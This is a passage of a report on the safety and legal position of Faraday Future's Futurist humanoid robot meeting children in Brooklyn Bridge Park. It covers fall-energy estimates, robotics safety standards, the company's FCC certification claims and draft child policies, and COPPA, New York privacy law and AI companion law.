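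- **Energy:** 55 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.85 m ≈ 459 joules

Moving the assumed standing centre of mass up or down by 10 centimetres changes the result by about 54 joules.

If the robot toppled stiffly from its feet, its head would reach the height of a child one metre tall when the robot was leaning about 55 degrees from vertical. By then its centre of mass would have dropped about 0.40 metres, releasing about 216 joules, and its head would be moving at roughly 10 miles per hour. The child wouldn't absorb all of that energy, and the robot might break its fall by bending its knees or putting out an arm. The injury would also depend on which part of the robot hit which part of the child, and this calculation doesn't estimate the chance of an injury.

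A fall involves much more energy than a collision at walking pace. At 1.4 metres per second, a 55-kilogram robot carries about 54 joules of kinetic energy. At the top speed of about 11 mph that Geeky Gadgets reported for the Futurist, it would carry about 665 joules. Engineers can limit the robot's speed to reduce the energy of a collision, but this doesn't reduce the energy of a fall, which depends on the robot's weight and height. They could program it to crouch or sit before it switches off, though this wouldn't help if the battery or controller failed suddenly.

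The other precaution is to keep people at a distance, because a robot of this height can hit someone nearly two metres away when it falls, and further away if its arm is stretched out. The people who danced and posed with it in Brooklyn were presumably closer than that.

### Falls and near misses in public

In February 2025, video from a festival in China showed a Unitree H1 humanoid lurching towards spectators behind a barrier before staff pulled it back. In November 2025, a Russian humanoid called AIdol fell on its face during its debut on a Moscow stage. Neither incident is known to have injured anyone, but in both cases the organisers had kept the audience away from the robot, which nobody did in Brooklyn Bridge Park.

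The Futurist's walk down Fifth Avenue went better, and Japan Today reported no collisions, but one walk is weak evidence of safety. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one outing in 1,000 ends in a fall, the company would need about 3,000 similar outings in a row without a fall. Twelve robots, each going out once a day, would need more than eight months to complete them.

### Which safety standards apply

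Standards like these are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires them. ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for self-balancing robots, best matches how the Futurist stays upright. But it covers only industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, which would rule out a park or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, though that exclusion might not apply to a Futurist that can also navigate by itself.

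In its original proposal for this draft, ISO explained that its standard for industrial robots didn't cover the risks of moving around, its standard for driverless trucks excluded self-balancing machines, and ISO 13482, its standard for personal care robots, didn't apply to industry. The draft fills this gap for factories and refers readers to ISO 13482 for homes.

ISO published the current version of ISO 13482 in 2014. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), extends it to service robots in personal and commercial settings. The vote on that draft closed in November 2024, but a standards catalogue still listed the revision as unpublished in April 2026. Another, earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set requirements common to service and industrial robots, and it describes service robots as including those used by people of any age.

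UL 3300, a North American standard, covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. That stated scope fits the Futurist's proposed jobs better than any of the ISO titles do.

| Standard | Scope | Status | Could it cover a humanoid in a park? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Published | Possibly |
| ISO 13482 revision | Service robots outside industry and medicine | Unpublished in April 2026 | Probably |
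| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots, among others | Published | Probably |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots | Committee draft in June 2026 | No |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft | Possibly |

A certificate under ISO 13482 or UL 3300 would be useful to a parent, but inspectors check things like whether a motor overheats or a finger fits into a joint, not whether the robot can look after a child.

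### The "U.S. regulatory certification"

On 25 January 2026, Faraday Future (2026) announced that its first robot had completed "U.S. regulatory certification", but didn't name the robot, the agency or the standard. A parent could easily take the phrase to mean that an official had checked whether the robot might hurt someone.

Judging by the company's later statements, the January certificate was almost certainly an equipment authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment. In April, Faraday Future (2026) announced that its robot dog had passed FCC tests and that the Futurist and the smaller Master had already passed "compliance certification". After the FCC restricted foreign robots in July, Faraday Future (2026) stated that it had FCC certification for every product it currently made and sold in the United States.

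An FCC authorisation mainly concerns radio emissions, limiting interference with other equipment and people's exposure to radio waves. It doesn't cover how a robot falls, how hard it grips or whether it stops for a child. The April announcement went further and described the robot dog as "fully compliant to all applicable safety, security, and spectrum standards". That wording is defensible only if "safety" means the kind the FCC regulates.

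Most consumer products don't need federal approval before they go on sale, but those designed mainly for children aged 12 or under must be tested by an accepted laboratory. A humanoid that adults buy to look after children probably isn't a children's product, because the adults are its intended users, though a programmable robot for young pupils might be.

The FCC's newer rule on robots is about national security. On 28 July, the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to a list of equipment that can't receive new authorisations. According to the government's security assessment, hostile actors could use such robots to watch Americans or take control of the robots remotely. The Department of War can exempt a device, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that robots authorised before that date may also be exempt.

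The current Futurist can therefore probably stay on sale even if, as its specifications suggest, a Chinese company makes the hardware. A new foreign-made version would probably need an exemption. The security concern also applies to families, because a stranger who took over a babysitting robot would control a camera, a microphone and 55 kilograms of machinery near a child. But the rule bars new models based on where they are made and sets no minimum level of security for American robots.

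### The company's own safety rules for children

Faraday Future has drafted much more cautious rules for a planned website where children aged 5 to 17 would write programs for its robots, including the Futurist. The drafts, dated 29 May 2026, were awaiting legal review and weren't in effect.

Faraday Future's draft *Terms of Service* (2026) would make parents responsible for keeping the robots away from infants and very young children. Children could operate the robots only with an adult on site. The draft warns that robots "may cause bodily injury or property damage" and tells families to carry suitable liability insurance. Each child's program would have to stay within limits on speed, force and working radius, and adults would be expected to report injuries within 72 hours. Faraday Future's pledge for children warns that a bug in their code could make a real robot "hurt someone".

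Families must keep the robot away from very young children, so it can't babysit them. The drafts cover robots running code that a seven-year-old may have written, which justifies extra caution. Finished software from the company might deserve more trust, but the robot would weigh the same and fall the same way. The terms also exclude uses that need fail-safe performance, where a failure could cause death or serious injury, and looking after a toddler alone seems to be one of them.

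In the April announcement, the company also listed its ability to "adequately insure its robotics products" among the risks to investors. Companies list many risks that never materialise, so this doesn't mean the Futurist is uninsured.

### Whether federal privacy law covers the park

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13. It covers commercial operators of websites and online services that are directed to these children or that knowingly collect personal information from them. Unless an exception applies, operators must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. Photographs, video and audio count as personal information if they contain a child's image or voice. Amendments that companies had to follow by 22 April 2026 added biometric identifiers, including faceprints and gait patterns, to the definition.

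It is harder to say whether a robot in a park is an online service. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, has applied the law to connected toys. In 2025 the agency acted against Apitor, a maker of robot toys, over location data collected through the toys' app. A Futurist that sends a child's question to ChatGPT over a network resembles those products much more closely than one that saves video to an internal drive while walking past a child.

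The robot's intended audience also matters. A walk in a public park is for everyone, which suggests that the service isn't directed to children, but singing to them and describing the robot as a future babysitter suggest that it is. Even if the robot was meant for a general audience, an operator who can see a four-year-old talking to it would struggle to deny knowing that a child was there.

Under an exception in COPPA, an operator can use a recording of a child's voice to answer a request without prior consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording for nothing else and deletes it immediately. A robot that turned a question into text and discarded the sound might qualify. Developers who kept the sound to train software couldn't rely on this exception.

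Faraday Future's draft *Privacy Policy* (2026) for the same children's website applies COPPA broadly. It classifies any robot recording that contains a child's image or voice as personal information, "regardless of how the data is later processed". The company would keep such recordings only if a parent gave separate, specific consent. It would not use children's data to train general-purpose AI, or to train movement or perception software for use outside the website.

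Under Faraday Future's *Notice to Parents* (2026), parents would consent to most of the site's features by email and then confirm. The notice describes a signed form as a stronger alternative for robot features that capture a child's voice or image. A team in a park could collect signed forms on a clipboard, but it would have to find each parent before recording the child.

These drafts show that people at the company had considered the problem five months before the outing and had written down a workable answer. The drafts would apply to registered users, not to children who met the robot in Brooklyn, and they don't show that the company broke the law there.

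### New York's laws

The New York Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, is broader than COPPA because it protects everyone under 18 and explicitly covers connected devices as well as websites and apps. An operator generally needs consent to process a minor's data unless the processing is strictly necessary for a permitted purpose, such as providing a service the minor asked for. For children under 13, the act follows COPPA's rules.

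The Futurist appears to be a connected device under the act if it can go online. The act protects users, and it is less clear whether a child in the park was one. A child who asks the robot for a song could reasonably be considered a user, but the case is much weaker for a child whom the camera happens to record in the background, even though the recording could be just as detailed. The act also requires either that the operator knows the user is a minor or that the device is aimed mainly at minors.

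New York City's biometric identifier law doesn't clearly apply to a robot in the park. It requires shops, restaurants and places of entertainment to post a sign at the entrance if they collect customers' biometric data, such as face scans. A company walking a robot through a public park doesn't obviously run any of these. The law also doesn't cover ordinary video unless software analyses it to identify people. It would matter more if robots took the bar jobs that Jerry Wang has proposed, because a bar whose robot recognised customers' faces would need a sign.

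New York's Civil Rights Law, which is older, is clearer about publicity. A company needs written consent to use a living person's picture or voice in advertising, and a parent must give it for a child. News coverage doesn't need this consent. The company could therefore film a crowd for its engineers under separate rules, but still need a parent's signature before putting a child's face in an advertisement.

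IBTimes UK didn't specify in its summary what data the developers collected, so nobody outside the company can tell from it which of these laws applied that day or whether anyone broke one.

### Notices and permits

Faraday Future's *FF Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on 31 March, wouldn't have told parents much. It covers the company's website, app, vehicles and some offline contact, but doesn't mention robots. According to the policy, the company's products aren't directed to children under 13, which is hard to reconcile with the later babysitter pitch. Parents can ask the company to delete information that a child has provided, but such a request might now have to go to FFR, which took over the robot business two days before the outing.

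Privacy professionals recommend more than the law clearly requires. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, guidance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, suggests posting notices at the entrances to areas where robots operate, explaining what the robots can record and whom to contact. It also recommends extra safeguards near playgrounds, of which Brooklyn Bridge Park has several. Since a roaming robot can't have a sign at every entrance, the notice could be attached to the robot, and its handlers could carry copies on cards.

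The Brooklyn Bridge Park Corporation manages the park and handles permits for events and commercial filming. The outing may have needed one, depending on details such as the size of the crew, its equipment and whether the company was promoting a product. Sing Tao's short account doesn't mention a permit. If the company applied for one, the application might help show whether it planned a test or a promotion, because applicants normally have to describe what they plan to do.

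### Laws on AI companions

Newer laws most directly address the robot's proposed job as a companion. New York has regulated AI companions since November 2025 and California since January 2026. Both laws define AI companions mainly by how the software behaves, so putting it inside a humanoid wouldn't by itself exempt it.

New York's definition covers AI that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a person and must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California adds protections for users the operator knows are minors, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit content.

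California exempts some stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they don't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce responses likely to stir a user's emotions. A Futurist that helped a child with fractions and kept no memory of her might fall outside both laws, but both would probably cover it if it remembered her birthday and asked each evening whether she was still sad about her friend.

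A brief meeting in the park, with a song and a photograph, is hardly a sustained relationship. The laws would become relevant once the robot was sold and met the same child every day.
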